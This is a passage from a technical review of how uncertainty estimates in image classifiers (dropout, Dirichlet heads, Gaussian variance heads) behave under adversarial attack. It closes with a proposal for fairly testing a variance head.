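The 37.6 per cent may be real protection, or a better attack may remove it too, because accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide gradients without showing any of the five signs, so passing the checklist doesn't establish that the protection is real.

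The information bottleneck, the design behind the KL score of Alemi and colleagues, is the design most similar to a variance head with a KL term. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) trained a handwritten-digit classifier that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of 256 features, with a KL penalty towards a standard normal. Under a one-step attack, its accuracy stayed well above 10 per cent even when each pixel could change by up to half the pixel range. Changes that large can turn every image solid grey, leaving any classifier to guess, so the one-step attack must have overstated the network's robustness. With a much smaller cap on the change, a 40-step attack reduced accuracy to zero once it had enough random starting points.

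A second bottleneck model fixes every variance at 1 and learns a centre for each class, much like ZClassifier's prototypes. On CIFAR-10, its best run kept 15.8 per cent accuracy under the strongest attacks, while ordinary networks fell to zero. Results varied so much between runs that Korshunova and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. If the model does improve robustness, it does so without a learned variance.

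Some positive results depend on an attacker who doesn't know about the noise. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, report that a random classifier on top of fixed features is much more robust, but they generated the attacks against an ordinary network.

Hiding the gradient is an especially weak defence for Gaussian logits because only the last step is random. An attacker can run the network once and then average over many draws. If the classifier itself averages 1,000 draws or uses one of the closed formulas, hardly any randomness remains to hide the gradient.

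### Does high uncertainty reveal an attack?

Adversarial images may lie away from natural ones, in regions where the model has learned little and its epistemic uncertainty should be high. An early detector measured how much a network's outputs varied under dropout. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that, on handwritten digits, this detector caught 96 per cent of images from two weak attacks, with under 1 per cent false alarms, but only 75 per cent from a stronger attack.

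Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, used photographs of cats and dogs. They fine-tuned a pretrained network with dropout near the output and ran it 20 times per image. They then tested how well each uncertainty measure separated attacked images from natural and noisy ones. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.73 under iterative attacks and 0.53 to 0.56 under one-step attacks. The entropy of the averaged probabilities had an AUROC of 0.05 to 0.07 under iterative attacks.

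Entropy does so badly because an attack works by raising the probability of a wrong class, which makes the prediction more confident. Reversing the score, so that low entropy signals an attack, would have given an AUROC of at least 0.93, well above that of mutual information. But an attacker could evade this detector by stopping at an ordinary level of confidence. Mutual information is vulnerable too. It can never exceed the entropy, so an attack that makes the network confident enough pushes both towards zero.

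Smith and Gal blamed dropout for approximating the distribution over weights too crudely, and expected better approximations to help. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Attacking Bayes* with several methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples the weights almost exactly but works only for small networks. All of the methods failed at detection, even under simple attacks meant only to change the predicted class. The team also checked the code behind earlier positive results, including Smith and Gal's, and traced those results to implementation errors.

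Dirichlet heads did no better. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier et al., 2020) attacked four kinds on CIFAR-10 and used the spread of the Dirichlet to pick out the attacked images. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.307, as in the ZClassifier results. Under the largest attacks, two heads scored 0.31, one 0.35 and one 0.43. For the two that scored 0.31, almost every attacked image looked more certain than the originals.

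Later tests mostly agree:

- *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that total and aleatoric scores worked best against a one-step attack and epistemic scores against an iterative one. A user doesn't know in advance which one to expect.
- *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 datasets. At 1/255, accuracy and entropy fell together on most of them.
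- *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) is an exception. Attacked images of landmines got clearly higher uncertainty under dropout, but the paper illustrates this with a handful of images, and the attacks ignored the uncertainty score.
- *USAD* (2026) gives up on judging single images. It compares whole groups of inputs, using the variance of their features and how those features respond to small random noise.

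### Attacks on the score itself

An attacker may change only a model's confidence and leave its predicted class the same. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) did this on ImageNet in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack makes correct predictions less confident and wrong ones more confident, and discards any change that would alter the predicted class. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so a lender that monitors only its model's accuracy would not detect the attack.

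Their measure is one minus the area under the abstention curve described earlier, so lower is better. In the table, the attacker's changes are capped at 0.005 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 1/255. The attacker could see the network's predicted labels but not its weights, and built the changes using a stand-in network. The last column gives the measure's value for a random confidence ranking, which equals the overall error rate.

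| Network and score | No attack | Attacked | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.240 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 0.064 | 0.279 | 0.224 |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 0.090 | 0.237 | 0.282 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.282 |

With full access, the ResNet-50 value rose to 0.555. Ranking every wrong answer above every right one would give 0.582, so the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. Accuracy stayed at 76.01 per cent throughout.

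Ensembles and dropout helped a little, but changes aimed at the softmax of ordinary networks also worked on networks with dropout, so the attacker didn't need to know about the dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has an extra output head that decides when to abstain. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67 to 7.72 per cent when they attacked that head, and to 8.29 per cent when they attacked the softmax instead. The attack needs the true labels or a good guess at them.

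Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They changed CIFAR-10 images to raise the spread of the Dirichlet and left the house-number images unchanged. The radius limits the total change to an image. A radius of 0.2, spread evenly over the pixels, changes each by about one brightness level out of 255, and a radius of 1 by about five. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve. With the standard test sets, guessing would score about 0.28 and a fully reversed ranking would score 0.154.

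| Dirichlet head | No attack | Radius 0.2 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 0.818 | 0.472 | 0.176 |
| Trained to copy an ensemble | 0.828 | 0.592 | 0.160 |
| Evidential | 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.179 |
| Prior network, trained with unfamiliar images | 0.544 | 0.300 | 0.156 |

Disguising house numbers as familiar images worked about as well. Training on attacked images made the heads more robust on familiar images or on unfamiliar ones, but not on both. Feng and colleagues found the same failure with Bayesian networks, which rejected mainly familiar images after an attack. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) again found that small changes, here to handwritten digits and letters, shifted entropy by a large amount.

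Adversarial training protects a network's predicted class better than it protects the confidence. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 detected its own errors with an AUROC of 0.868 on ordinary images and 0.777 under a 100-step attack on the predicted class. An AUROC of 0.777 is still useful, but the attack didn't target the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against attacks that did.

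### What a fair test of a variance head would need

None of these experiments attacked a network that predicts a Gaussian variance for each logit from the input, so there is no direct measurement of how that variance behaves under attack. The closest cases are Korshunova and colleagues' bottleneck, which has variances for features rather than logits, and SelectiveNet's abstention head, which has no Gaussian.

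There is still reason to expect the uncertainty estimate to be vulnerable to attack. In the earlier two-class example, a mean of 4 and a variance of 7.64 give a probability of 0.88. An attacker who pushes the variance to zero raises the probability to 0.98 without changing the mean. With two classes, the variance cannot change which class is predicted, so an attack on the variance head alone would not change accuracy.

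A fair test would give the attacker the variance head's weights and let them average over the draws or use a closed formula. It would include separate attacks on the class, on the variance score and on both together, raising the limit on perturbation size until accuracy reaches zero. Since the classifier is random, an attack should count as a success only if it works on repeated draws.

The baseline should be a plain softmax on the same features, tested against an attack on its own confidence. A copy of the network with every variance fixed at one value would show whether the predicted variances contribute anything. Researchers should also report any AUROC far below 0.5, because it means the model looks unusually certain about the attacked images, and a defender who hasn't checked for this would take that certainty as a reason to trust them.
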